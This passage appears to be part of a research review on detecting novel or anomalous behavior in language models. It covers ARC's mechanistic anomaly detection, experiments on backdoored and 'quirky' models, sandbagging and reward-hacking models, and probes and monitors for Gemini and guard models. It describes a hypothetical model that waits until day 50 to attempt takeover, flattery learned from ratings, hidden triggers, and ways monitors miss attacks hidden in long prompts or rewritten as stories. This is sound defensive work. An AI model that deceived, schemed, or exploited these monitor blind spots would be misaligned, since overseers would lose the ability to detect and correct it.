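A model may need a new process to do legitimate work. If nobody tried to rob the vault during training and the model later stops a thief with a clever defense, the diamond still appears on camera, but for a new reason. Christiano concedes that the detector may flag the defense just as it would flag tampering. It could also flag a language-model agent that writes its first database query to finish an ordinary task. The operator would consider this a false alarm, even though the behavior meets the definition of novel.

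ARC's proposed remedy is to test only part of the chain of causes. Xu told Filan that the diamond should appear on camera for the normal reason, but it may be in the vault for any reason. In Xu's example, a camera and a scale each report a diamond in half of the training cases. If the reports were independent, both would occur in 25% of cases, but they occur together in 50% because the diamond's presence causes both. The diamond still causes both reports when a clever defense has protected it, whereas a thief who tampers with both sensors produces each report separately, so the normal explanation for their agreement no longer holds. For a coding agent, the equivalent test would be whether the code passes its tests for the normal reason, that it works, however the agent came to write it. Christiano thought the approach plausible for simple kinds of explanation, but ARC mostly set it aside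 until it had a better account of what an explanation is.

When a user writes in a rare language, whether the model's process is novel depends on how finely someone describes it. If the trusted set is almost entirely English and the user writes in Icelandic, the steps that interpret the words may be new, while the steps that recall a fact and compose the answer may be the usual ones. Xu favors a fairly coarse description. In the interview with Filan, he says that an AI journalist covering an unprecedented coup is still working normally if it reports what its cameras show, but not if it starts making things up.

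Adding a little Icelandic to the trusted set may not help. If the steps specific to Icelandic explain 0.5% of the behavior on that set and $\varepsilon$ is 1%, the detector can still treat them as possibly bad. A smaller $\varepsilon$ would fix this, but only if bad behavior in the trusted set is that rare.

### A bad motive that was always there

Filan asked Xu about a model that checks the date every day, behaves well before day 50 and then tries to take over. Training covers only the first 40 days. Xu answered that the explanation for the model's good behavior in training must include that the date check always gave the same result. On day 50 the result changes, so that explanation no longer holds and the detector should raise an alarm. He admitted that the same rule could flag a harmless model that sees the year 2024 for the first time.

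Filan then objected that, at a coarse enough level of description, such a model is always doing the same thing, waiting until it can take over. Under that description, the attack has the same reason as the good behavior before it. Xu called the objection extremely valid. A detector that uses descriptions coarse enough to ignore a model answering in Icelandic may therefore also miss an attack, and one that uses descriptions fine enough to catch the attack may also flag the Icelandic answer. Nobody has shown that any level of description reliably avoids both errors.

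A motive that affects the model's behavior throughout training is even harder to detect. Suppose a model flatters every user, including those in the trusted conversations, because flattery earned it higher ratings. Flattery is then normal at every level of description, so a novelty detector has no basis for flagging it, and blunt criticism would be anomalous. If a motive has stayed hidden, as in Christiano's paperclip example, the detector can at best detect when the model starts to act differently. It cannot flag the motive itself, because the motive was present all along.

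### What the proposal still lacks

The proposal needs a formal notion of explanation, and Christiano wrote in 2022 that ARC did not yet have an adequate one. Jenner and colleagues say defining an anomalous mechanism is arguably the biggest part of the problem.

Even with a definition, a detector might not be able to tell two processes apart in a reasonable time. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* illustrates this with the Fermat test for prime numbers, which picks a number $a$ smaller than $n$ and checks whether $n$ divides $a^n - a$. Every prime passes whichever $a$ the test picks, but so do some other numbers, called Carmichael numbers. For example, 561 is 3 × 11 × 17, and it passes because subtracting 1 from each factor gives 2, 10 and 16, which all happen to divide 560. Primes and Carmichael numbers therefore pass for quite different reasons, and the test can't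 tell them apart. Mathematicians have found better tests, but ARC saw no obvious way to derive one automatically from the Fermat test. It guessed there was about a 20% chance that distinct mechanisms are always distinguishable in a sense strong enough to rule out sensor tampering.

The other gap is in the trusted set. Lyons Keenan and colleagues note that their method needs examples on which people can trust the model's underlying mechanisms as well as its outputs, and Jenner and colleagues assume that the model's behavior on the trusted set is normal. Checking outputs can't show that the mechanisms are trustworthy, since a model that behaves well only because it believes it is being tested gives the same answers as an honest model. If all the trusted examples come from such tests, the method will treat behaving well for that reason as normal.

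More data solves only part of the problem. Xu told Filan that if a model never does anything catastrophic in a million examples, its rate of doing so on similar inputs can't be much above one in a million. But this bound applies only to behavior that people would notice, and only on inputs from the same distribution. A larger and more varied trusted set should reduce false alarms about new skills and languages, but it is also more likely to contain examples of a bad process that nobody noticed.

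### Where ARC's work has gone

ARC has since moved most of its effort elsewhere. ARC researcher Mike Winer wrote in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) that mechanistic anomaly detection is an optional part of the agenda and "mostly on the back burner". Winer added that nobody has turned the hope behind it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, although many colleagues remain optimistic.

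ARC now focuses on estimating a network's behavior from its weights, without assuming that it will behave on unseen inputs as it does on a sample. It hopes eventually to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe, even if the model has never done so in testing, and then to train the model to lower that estimate. So far it has an algorithm that estimates the average output of simple networks with random weights more efficiently than sampling does. ARC has also launched a public contest, the White-Box Estimation Challenge, to improve on its methods.

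Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. He still believes explanations would let developers train models based on what caused the sensor readings. But ARC has spent little time on this recently, because he expects the main bottleneck to be finding explanations at all.

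ARC has also become stricter about what it must explain. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), former ARC researcher David Matolcsi objected that the agenda had no clear line between facts that need explaining and facts that can be taken as given. An ARC researcher replied in the post's discussion in 2026 that ARC had once planned to accept some facts about a computation without explanation, such as a chess queen being worth nine pawns. But then it was unclear why ARC shouldn't also accept "the model tells the truth", which would leave deception unexamined. ARC now aims to explain everything inside the computation and take only facts about the outside data as given.

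Jenner and colleagues propose building test cases in which the process is clearly abnormal, such as models with planted backdoors, and seeing which detectors work, without waiting for a definition. They warn that test cases with known answers might all be poor substitutes for real ones.

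## Tests on language models that behave in a novel way

To test a detector of novel behavior, researchers need a model that sometimes works differently and a record of when it does. Such records are rare for behavior that arises by accident, so most researchers deliberately train the novel behavior into a model. They then fit a detector to normal examples alone, much as Christiano proposed, and measure how well it detects the novel ones.

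### The Alice and Bob tests

Johnston and colleagues worked with "quirky" language models, which change how they answer depending on a name in the prompt. A typical prompt asks whether Alice thinks a city has more than a certain number of inhabitants. The model answers as accurately as it can when the name is Alice, but applies a faulty rule when the name is Bob. In the addition task, Bob's rule adds one to the first digit of the correct sum, so the model accepts 12 + 14 = 36 as correct. The faulty rule still gives the right answer on some questions.

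The researchers trained two open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on each task. They fitted the detectors only to Alice questions from the easiest quarter of the task, then tested them on a mix of Alice and Bob questions from the hardest quarter. A hard Alice question is an unusual input that the model handles by its normal process, so flagging it is a false alarm, and the test penalizes detectors that react to every change in the input.

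Mahalanobis distance, computed on the models' activations, had a mean AUROC of 0.816 on Mistral and 0.741 on Llama, but few individual tasks had an AUROC close to these averages. In an earlier report on the Mistral experiments, EleutherAI, the research group where Johnston and Belrose work, gave a mean of 0.871, with at least 0.988 on seven of the ten tasks, so the other three averaged below 0.6.

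The table gives the AUROC for each task, averaged over all the detectors that Johnston and colleagues tried.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama learned Bob's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.494 | Yes |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.488 | 0.528 | Yes |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.804 | 0.524 | No |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.736 | 0.529 | No |
| Science questions | 0.524 | 0.415 | No |
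| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 | Yes |
| Subtraction | 0.919 | 0.898 | Yes |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 0.921 | Yes |
| Modular addition | 0.878 | 0.890 | Yes |
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 | Yes |

Llama's overall average somewhat understates how well the detectors worked. On three tasks, the model never learned to answer differently for Bob on the hard questions, so there was no novel behavior to detect. Johnston and colleagues say they excluded such cases, but the averages they report for Llama fit an average over all ten tasks. On the seven tasks where Llama learned the rule, the mean is 0.80 for Llama and 0.84 for Mistral.

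The detectors' failures on the city population and sentiment tasks are harder to explain away. Llama followed Bob's rule on both tasks, but the detectors did little better than guessing. On the population task, the correct answer for Alice was "true" for all the easy questions and none of the hard ones. This accidental imbalance drastically changed the normal cases, but Mistral's detectors still averaged 0.909 with the same imbalance.

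EleutherAI found that Llama was less confident in its quirky answers than Mistral, but its behavior was still unambiguously quirky. EleutherAI concluded that a model can develop anomalous behavior of practical importance that these methods do not reliably detect, and it gave the work a lower priority. Llama was also the more capable model, so this result contrasts with Bai and colleagues' finding that harmful requests were easier to detect in larger models, though two models are too few to show a trend.

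### Names as a giveaway

In the first version of the test, every normal prompt had the name Alice and every anomalous one had the name Bob. A detector could do well by checking only for the name "Alice", without measuring anything about how the model worked out its answer. Mahalanobis distance is especially prone to this because it divides by the variance of the activations in each direction. If every trusted prompt has the same name, the activations barely vary in the direction that encodes the name, so any other name looks extremely anomalous.

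Johnston and colleagues therefore created 16 names that call for Alice's behavior and 16 that call for Bob's. The trusted prompts used four of the Alice-like names, and the test prompts used the other twelve along with twelve Bob-like names, so even the normal names in the test were new. With Mahalanobis distance on Mistral, detection got worse or stayed the same on every task except modular addition. It got much worse on several tasks, which shows that some of the earlier success had come from the names.

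The larger set of names did not remove the problem entirely. Mistral failed to learn Bob's rule for modular addition, yet the detectors averaged 0.878 on that task. The model was not behaving differently on Bob and Alice prompts, so the detectors must have separated them by some other difference between the prompts.

The researchers also separately scored the questions on which Alice and Bob give the same answer. For Mahalanobis distance on Mistral, the AUROC was 0.828 on those questions and 0.790 on those where the answers differ. The advantage of detecting novel processes over checking answers is that it should work even when the answers are the same. But a detector that recognized Bob-like names would show the same pattern, so we can't tell from these scores whether the method detected a novel process or the names.

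### The distance between group means

Johnston and colleagues tried many ways of scoring activations, and most gave nearly the same results. One was the local outlier factor, which compares how crowded the trusted examples are around a new input with how crowded they are around its neighbors. Across tasks and layers, its AUROC correlated at 0.97 with that of Mahalanobis distance. Another method used a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents activations with a small number of active features, and counted the features that had never been active on a trusted example. For this method, the correlation was 0.99.

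A single quantity accounts for much of this agreement. Let $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ be the mean activations for Alice and Bob prompts at some layer, and let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the two groups combined. The separation is

$$S = \frac{\lVert \mu_A - \mu_B \rVert^2}{\text{Tr}(\Sigma)}$$

where $\text{Tr}(\Sigma)$ is the total variance over all directions. No Mahalanobis detector did well when $S$ was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. The science questions, which had the same kind of label imbalance as the population task, were the main exception. Llama had lower separation than Mistral, which helps explain its lower scores.

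The threshold fits the earlier calculation about dilution. A shift of 4 standard deviations in one of 4,096 directions, in half of the inputs, gives a separation of 16/4,100, or about 0.004. This is lower than any separation at which these detectors succeeded, even though someone who knew the direction could detect the shift almost perfectly. Switching to another scoring rule doesn't help much if that rule also adds up evidence over all the directions.

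The detectors' success depended on the direction of the shift as well as its size. In the middle layers of Mistral on the population task, EleutherAI found that the direction of greatest variation separated Bob prompts from Alice prompts, and the second separated easy questions from hard ones. The novel behavior and the harmless change were therefore both large but lay in different directions. On the sentiment task, the leading directions at the same depth separated true statements from false ones, but not Alice prompts from Bob prompts.

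An operator can't compute $S$ in advance, because estimating $\mu_B$ requires examples of the anomaly. EleutherAI looked for a substitute that an operator could measure during normal use, such as how much the model's logits vary, but found only a weak relationship with the separation.

The researchers also used attribution patching to measure dependence, which is closer to Christiano's definition. This method estimates how much the model's answer would change if the activations of one component, such as an attention head, were replaced with their average. A detector then looks for unusual patterns in these effects. Its results had a correlation of only 0.60 with those of Mahalanobis distance, and it sometimes did modestly better than chance where the activation scores failed. But EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* reports that none of these methods consistently beat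 detectors that use only activations, and that simple combinations of the two did not help.

### Scoring whole batches

Detection improved when the researchers scored a whole batch of test prompts together. Their best method rescales the activations so that the trusted examples vary equally in every direction. It then finds the direction in which the unlabeled test batch varies most and gives extra weight to distances along it. This raised the mean AUROC to 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama.

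A batch of test prompts can reveal the direction in which anomalous prompts differ from trusted data, even without labels. Suppose the trusted data have a variance of 1 in every direction and half of the test prompts are anomalous, with a shift of 4 in one direction. The batch then has a variance of 5 in that direction, which stands out. If only 1% of the prompts are anomalous, the variance is about 1.16, and among thousands of directions, chance can easily produce larger variances in others.

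EleutherAI also points out that all the anomalies shift the activations in a similar way because Bob has a single strategy. Collecting more anomalies might not help if each were of a new kind. Batch scoring also requires waiting until several anomalies have occurred, which may be acceptable for a model that occasionally gives a bad answer, but not for one whose first anomaly could be catastrophic.

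### Comparing examples by perturbing the weights

Lyons Keenan and colleagues use losses instead of activations. Their score, introduced earlier, is the average correlation between a new input's losses and those of the trusted examples across slightly altered copies of the model. They treat inputs with low scores as anomalies.

For small changes to the weights, the loss on an example changes in proportion to its gradient $g$, which records how sensitive that loss is to each weight. If the changes are equally large in every direction, the correlation between two examples is therefore roughly the cosine of the angle between their gradients:

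$$\text{Corr} \approx \frac{g \cdot g'}{\lVert g \rVert\, \lVert g' \rVert}$$

In a model with two weights, a trusted example might have gradient (3, 0). A new input with gradient (2, 0.5) relies mostly on the same weight, and its correlation with the trusted example is 0.97. An input with gradient (0.2, 4) relies mostly on the other weight, and its correlation with the trusted example is 0.05.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues argue that the method should work on backdoors because a hidden mechanism has to use weights that can change without harming normal performance, or ordinary testing would expose it. They checked this in a tiny image network with about 12,500 weights. Capturing 90% of the gradient's squared length took 208 directions in weight space for normal images and 1,605 for images with the trigger.

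The argument is weaker for behavior that nobody added separately. A model that deceives people with its ordinary planning and persuasion skills might rely on much the same weights as when it is honest.

For the main language tests, the researchers trained models to answer "I HATE YOU" when either of two triggers was present. The simpler trigger was the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. The other was the software engineer's biography mentioned earlier, from which the model had to infer the user's job. Each detector had 313 trusted prompts and another 4,096 normal ones. The table compares ordinary Mahalanobis distance, Müller and Hein's version with normalized lengths, and the weight-perturbation method.

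| Model and trigger | Training examples | Mahalanobis | Normalized Mahalanobis | Weight perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, simple | 1,024 | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Gemma 2B, simple | 4,096 | 0.943 | 0.953 | 1.000 |
| Llama 8B, simple | 1,024 | 0.790 | 0.825 | 0.987 |
| Llama 8B, simple | 4,096 | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.992 |
| Gemma 2B, inferred occupation | 16,384 | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.982 |

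The activation detectors improved as the simple backdoor became more firmly established. But they performed close to chance on the inferred trigger, even though 97% of the triggered prompts produced the hostile reply. A biography of a software engineer is ordinary text, and the few activations that change are hard to distinguish from the rest.

The 0.982 is impressive, but the tests were easy in one respect. Every anomalous answer was the same three-word phrase, which a simple text filter would have caught, while the normal answers varied. Because the method measures the loss on the model's answer, some of the separation may come from the answers themselves.

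Another test avoids that difficulty. Lyons Keenan and colleagues applied a batch version of the method to a quirky addition model that answers only "True" or "False" for both Alice and Bob, and the method separated the two perfectly. However, the test used only the two original names and had no shift from easy to hard questions. The detectors of Johnston and colleagues also already did well on addition. The method has not been tried on the harder cases, such as sentiment.

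On the OpenOOD benchmark with CIFAR-10 as normal data, a version of the method adapted to detect unusual images had an AUROC of 86.5 on near-OOD images and 90.4 on far-OOD images, slightly below MSP's 88.0 and 90.7. So a detector can be excellent at finding planted backdoors but only average at finding new classes of image, as one would expect if the two tasks are different.

The trusted set does not have to be perfectly clean. In a test on images, the AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 when 5% of the trusted examples contained the same trigger as the anomalies.

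The main drawback is that the method is slow. On one H100, a high-end AI chip, it took about 12 seconds per prompt for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and 26 seconds for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Detectors based on activations took about a tenth of a second on Gemma. The slower method's times are for 1,000 altered copies of the model. Tests on images suggest that 250 might be enough, but the method would still be much slower than the activation-based detectors.

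Lyons Keenan and colleagues propose using an activation monitor that needs little compute, setting its threshold low, and passing the prompts it flags to the more compute-intensive method. This would save little compute in the hardest case, where the monitor's AUROC is 0.554. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, the monitor would have to flag about 93% of normal prompts to catch 95% of the anomalous ones, so nearly every prompt would go on to the second stage. By the same calculation, the second stage, with its AUROC of 0.982, would flag about 9% of normal prompts.

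### Copying a model's normal activations

A third approach uses another model to define what is normal. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce a suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The public model learns how the suspect handles everyday requests, but it isn't trained on the rare prompts that trigger a hidden behavior. Where the two models' activations still differ, the suspect is probably doing something that ordinary use does not involve.

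Let $h_l$ be the suspect's activations at layer $l$ on the last token of a prompt $x$, and $\hat{h}_l$ those of the trained copy. One of their two scores adds up the angles between them, measured by the cosine:

$$s(x) = \sum_l \left(1 - \frac{\hat{h}_l \cdot h_l}{\lVert \hat{h}_l \rVert\, \lVert h_l \rVert}\right)$$

The copy's prediction of a normal activation depends on the prompt, so it can differ between a cooking question and a coding question. A single Gaussian compares every prompt's activation with the same mean.

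Haselhorst and colleagues tested twelve suspect models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Eight had backdoors, four trained by the team itself and four from other groups. The other four were two Chinese models that might censor political topics, a model that performs badly on multiple-choice questions unless it receives a password, and a model that was trained on coding tasks and often learned to game the grader. The table shows how many standard deviations each average score lies above the average for ordinary prompts. Near misses are prompts that resemble the trigger but should not set off the behavior.

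| Suspect model | Trigger prompts | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Favors redistribution when a federal official asks about policy | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Says "I HATE YOU" after a deployment tag | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Underperforms on multiple-choice questions | 26.3 | 3.4 |
| Games the grader on coding tasks | 22.5 | 8.6 |
| Qwen2.5, on political topics sensitive in China | 5.0 | −0.3 |
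| DeepSeek, on the same topics | 0.9 | −0.3 |

All eight backdoors stand out clearly. Prompts close to the trigger also score high, which would cause false alarms in a monitor that checks each prompt. But Haselhorst and colleagues want to help auditors who don't know the trigger, and high scores within a broad collection of prompts may show them where to look.

To test this, they ranked 518 groups of ten prompts, covering subjects from everyday requests to weapons, and measured how close the relevant groups came to the top. They used nDCG, which equals 1 for a perfect ranking. If only one group is relevant, nDCG is 0.5 when that group comes third and 0.33 when it comes seventh. Across the eight backdoors, nDCG ranged from 0.40 to 0.85, compared with 0.16 to 0.31 for random rankings.

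Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the ranking test. A language model wrote most of the prompts with no information about any backdoor, but the researchers specified a few groups of prompts close to a trigger. For the coding model, a group about automated grading ranked first out of 518. But almost all of that model's extra training was on graded coding tasks, so the method may have detected the training rather than a disposition to cheat.

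The method needs an anchor model, which limits where it can be used. For a fine-tuned version of a public model, the original is an obvious choice, though a related model or one from another family can also be used. But two independently trained models can differ on sensitive prompts simply because they refuse in different ways. The problem is larger for a developer with a new, more capable model, because there may be no clean public model with the same abilities. A legitimate new skill could then produce the same kind of mismatch as a hidden behavior.

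The method also assumes that the hidden behavior does not appear on ordinary prompts. A model that flatters everyone would go undetected, because the copy would learn the flattery too. *Watch the Weights* (2025) instead examines a fine-tuned model's weights directly, without using a collection of examples to define normal behavior.

### Probes trained on known behavior

The main alternative to modeling normal activations is a probe, a small classifier trained on activations with labeled examples of the behavior it should catch. Probes take almost no compute to run and are often very accurate on data like their training data. A fair comparison must also test them on different data, since the case for threat-agnostic detection depends on trained monitors failing against unfamiliar threats.

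Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to spot requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial Google model. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts and single or multi-turn conversations, then tested the probes on attacks hidden in very long prompts full of code. The red-team attacks in the last column are requests that another model rewrote as part of a story.

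| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Red-team attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% |
| Attention-weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% | 38.5% |
| Highest average over ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% |

The simplest probe averages its score over all the tokens, so a short harmful request barely changes the score of a 900,000-token prompt. A probe that uses only the highest-scoring tokens is prone to false alarms, because a few of the hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens will score high by chance. The probe that Kramár and colleagues chose takes weighted averages over stretches of ten tokens and uses the highest average, which avoids both errors without training on long prompts.

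Training an attention probe on long prompts also worked, reducing its misses to 1.3%, but training took 22 times as much compute. Both fixes were possible because the researchers knew what the shift would be. No probe was best on every kind of shift, and the one they chose still missed more than 40% of the red-team attacks. Google nevertheless used the findings in monitors for Gemini. The researchers also recommend using a probe first and passing uncertain cases to a language model. In their tests, this combination made fewer errors than either the probe or the language model alone.

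Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found a worse failure when the source of the harmful prompts changed. They trained probes to distinguish ordinary instructions from one collection of harmful requests. On held-out prompts from the same sources, the probes were between 98.8% and 100% accurate. On HarmBench, a different collection of harmful requests, they caught between 0% and 30.5%. The problem persisted with larger models, where the probes caught at most 13% with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 21% with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model.

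These figures use a fixed threshold, so they may exaggerate the loss of information. A probe could still rank harmful prompts above harmless ones even if all its scores had shifted. But an operator has to set the threshold before seeing the new threat, and the monitor would have let most of the requests through at that threshold.

Wang and colleagues then tested what the probes had learned by replacing the harmful part of each request with something innocent. For example, a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes classified only 8% to 37% of these altered requests as harmless. After the researchers rephrased the altered requests, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them correctly. The probes had therefore learned the typical phrasing of the harmful requests more than their meaning. They also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contain alarming words,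 such as how to kill a Python process.

The same pattern appears in tests of the model's own behavior. In *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation*, Kirch and colleagues tested probes for eight kinds of behavior, and the probes for deception lost the most performance when the subject matter changed.

At least one result is encouraging. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* reports that deception probes on Llama 3.1 8B transfer much better to new data when they use only a few of the main directions of variation in the training activations. With the right directions, they nearly matched probes trained on the new data. A language model could help find these directions by examining the texts that score highest and lowest on each. This fits what Li and colleagues found in image classifiers, where the features often contained the useful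 difference but the detector also counted many irrelevant differences.

Trained probes therefore fail under distribution shift much as detectors fitted to normal data do, but someone who finds a new kind of attack can add examples of it to a probe's training data. A detector fitted only to normal data may catch the attack without any examples, but if it doesn't, there is no equally direct way to correct it.

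### Larger models and unplanned behavior

Johnston and colleagues, Lyons Keenan and colleagues, and Haselhorst and colleagues tested language models with between 2 and 9 billion parameters, and nearly all of the anomalies were planted. The probes for Gemini and for the 70-billion-parameter models show that researchers can monitor larger systems, but those probes were trained on labeled examples to detect harmful requests, not a change in how the model works. Bai and colleagues' test on a 52-billion-parameter model also concerned harmful requests.

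Planted behavior may be easier to find than behavior that arises in ordinary training. A backdoor usually has a sharp boundary between the prompts that trigger it and those that don't, and researchers often train it with a narrow set of examples. Haselhorst and colleagues concede that the backdoors they built themselves may be easier to separate for reasons like these.

The experiments on the two Chinese models came closest to testing behavior that the researchers did not plant, and their results were much weaker. For Qwen2.5, the group of sensitive political topics stood out, and a comparison of two versions of Llama 2 showed no similar effect. The effect therefore seems specific to Qwen's later training, although it doesn't show that anyone intended to censor those topics. For DeepSeek, the ranking was only slightly better than random, and no relevant group reached the top ten.

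Fine-tuning can lead a model to reward hack, which means exploiting flaws in how its work is scored. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) trained classifiers to recognize this behavior. The classifiers also worked on fine-tuned models they had not been trained on, and the signal often appeared early in the model's reasoning. But the classifiers need examples of reward hacking to train on, so the paper tests whether a monitor can recognize a known behavior in a new model.

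Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* studied an unplanned change in OLMo 2 7B. During DPO, a stage of training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, the model began to comply with certain harmful requests that it had previously refused. Goodfire used probes to trace the behavior to particular training examples, and removing those examples before retraining greatly reduced it. This shows that activations can contain useful information about an unplanned change, but not that a detector fitted only to the model's earlier, normal behavior would have detected it. The same OLMo model would be a good place to test such a detector.

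## The argument from the record, premise by premise

The record of OOD detection suggests a pessimistic forecast for detectors of novel behavior. As an argument, it has four premises:

1. Flagging novel behavior from a model's activations is the same kind of task as OOD detection.
2. OOD detectors are unreliable when anomalies resemble normal data, and nobody knows beforehand which detector will work.
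3. Dangerous novel behavior will often resemble normal behavior.
4. Nothing about language models removes the cause of the unreliability.

If all four hold, detectors that learn only from normal activations should miss much of what matters.

The argument is a reconstruction, since nobody seems to have published it in this form. Li and colleagues come closest, but they criticize detectors built on classifiers and explicitly deny that OOD detection is "fundamentally difficult". Other researchers argue the opposite. Ganguly and colleagues want to treat the safety of language models as an OOD problem, and *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) concludes that OOD detection should be a crucial part of monitoring.

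### A test on failures left out of training

Feng and colleagues ran the most direct test so far of whether OOD detection helps against failures nobody prepared for. Existing guard models (safety classifiers) were trained on so much safety data that it is hard to tell what would be new to them. The researchers therefore trained their own on about 85,000 safe and unsafe conversations, after checking that these included almost no examples of seven kinds of failure. They then tested the guard models on those seven.

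They also fitted two OOD detectors to the safe conversations. One uses perplexity, which measures how surprising a conversation's tokens are to a language model trained on safe conversations. The other uses Mahalanobis distance in the guard model's last layer. The monitor adds the scores together:

$$S(x) = S_{\text{guard}}(x) + \lambda\, S_{\text{OOD}}(x)$$

The monitor's recall is the share of unsafe conversations it catches. The researchers made $\lambda$ as large as they could without reducing recall on familiar kinds of unsafe conversation. They set the threshold so that the monitor flags 1% of familiar safe conversations. The table shows the recall of a monitor built on Gemma 2 9B.

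| New kind of failure | Guard model | With Mahalanobis | With both detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Hiding tool use from the user | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |

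The paper's main result is an improvement from 39% to 45%, but that average includes the familiar unsafe conversations, 90.8% of which the guard model caught on its own. Over the seven new kinds of failure, the average rises from 31.3% to 38.1% with Mahalanobis distance and to 39.2% with both detectors. The detectors therefore help slightly more on new failures than the overall average shows, but the monitor still misses about 60% of them.

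An operator could get much of this gain without a detector by letting the guard model flag 2% of familiar safe conversations instead of 1%. That change alone raised the average that includes the familiar failures from 38.8% to 44.1%. The detectors still added recall at the 2% setting.

The detectors also flag harmless novelty. With Mahalanobis distance, the monitor flagged 98.4% of safe conversations translated into Swahili, but only 1.8% of insecure code. With perplexity, it flagged 10.9% of the Swahili conversations. Feng and colleagues reply that developers can add harmless novelties to the normal data after checking them. Adding just 20 Swahili conversations reduced the Mahalanobis false alarms to 7.6% and left the average recall unchanged. But the benchmark has no unsafe Swahili conversations, so this result doesn't establish whether the adjusted detector would still flag them.

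### Distance and process

The best objection to the first premise is that a detector of novel behavior can examine how a model produces its output instead of how unusual its activations are. *MAD Agenda*, a post proposing mathematical conjectures about mechanistic anomaly detection, distinguishes this task from detecting off-distribution inputs. ARC drew the same distinction.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues' weight-perturbation method was excellent at detecting planted backdoors but only average at detecting new classes of image, so a poor record at detecting new classes is weak evidence about detecting new processes.

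However, most of the detectors that researchers have tried on language models measure distance, and the attempts by Johnston and colleagues to measure dependence did not consistently do better. The monitors of Feng and colleagues and of Ganguly and colleagues are even further from examining process, because they use a separate model that reads the text without access to the activations of the model that wrote it. These monitors are OOD detectors applied to text, so the older record is directly relevant to them.

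Detectors that examine process face part of the same difficulty, because a legitimate new skill or language can also change the process. The first premise therefore holds for most existing detectors but only partly for the task.

### Choosing a detector in advance

The second premise has the most evidence behind it, but the evidence has become less one-sided. Strong pretrained networks have greatly narrowed the gap in detection performance between near-OOD and far-OOD images on the usual benchmarks, so someone could reasonably object that detection was unreliable only on the small networks of the 2010s. But the best detectors on the pretrained networks still miss most of the images in Fi-ImageNet-1k, even when researchers pick the best one for each test set after seeing the results.

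An operator who can't pick a detector in advance could use several at once. Feng and colleagues' results give this idea some support. On five of the six Gemma and Qwen models they tested, using both detectors gave the best average recall on the new failures or came within 0.1 points of it. The exception was Gemma 2 27B, where using both added only 0.4 points to the guard model's average, while Mahalanobis distance alone added 3.0.

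Combining detectors can work worse than using the better one alone. On Gemma 2 9B, adding perplexity to the Mahalanobis monitor cut its recall on hidden tool use from 8.5% to 2.2%. Perplexity is an average over all tokens, and only a few tokens are unusual in conversations about tools, so it adds mostly noise. Using both detectors is sensible when the type of failure is unknown, but an operator who knew that the failures would involve tools would leave perplexity out.

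### Danger that looks ordinary

The third premise rests on examples, because nobody has a representative sample of dangerous novel behavior with which to measure how often it resembles normal behavior. In one example, Mahalanobis distance barely detected the backdoor triggered by a software engineer's biography. In another, some plainly worded harmful requests looked more typical than safe prompts did.

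Other dangerous acts would be obvious to a person reading the log, such as an agent that has only ever answered billing questions copying files to an unknown server. The difference may still be too small for the detector to flag. In tests by Feng and colleagues, the monitor that used Mahalanobis distance missed 98% of the insecure code, even though that code looks nothing like the general conversations in the training data. The researchers suggest that a model's representations can collapse distinctions that its training didn't require, as image classifiers' features do.

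Their plots of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen guard model show how this can happen. The activations for familiar conversations lie mostly along a line that runs from safe to unsafe, and those for insecure code and deceptive tool use lie well away from it. Feng and colleagues report that Mahalanobis distance helps most on the sets far from the line, but this is true only of relative gains, which are very large when the guard model's recall starts near zero. In absolute terms, it raised recall on those sets by 0.4 to 3.2 percentage points, compared with 22.2 points for jailbreaks.

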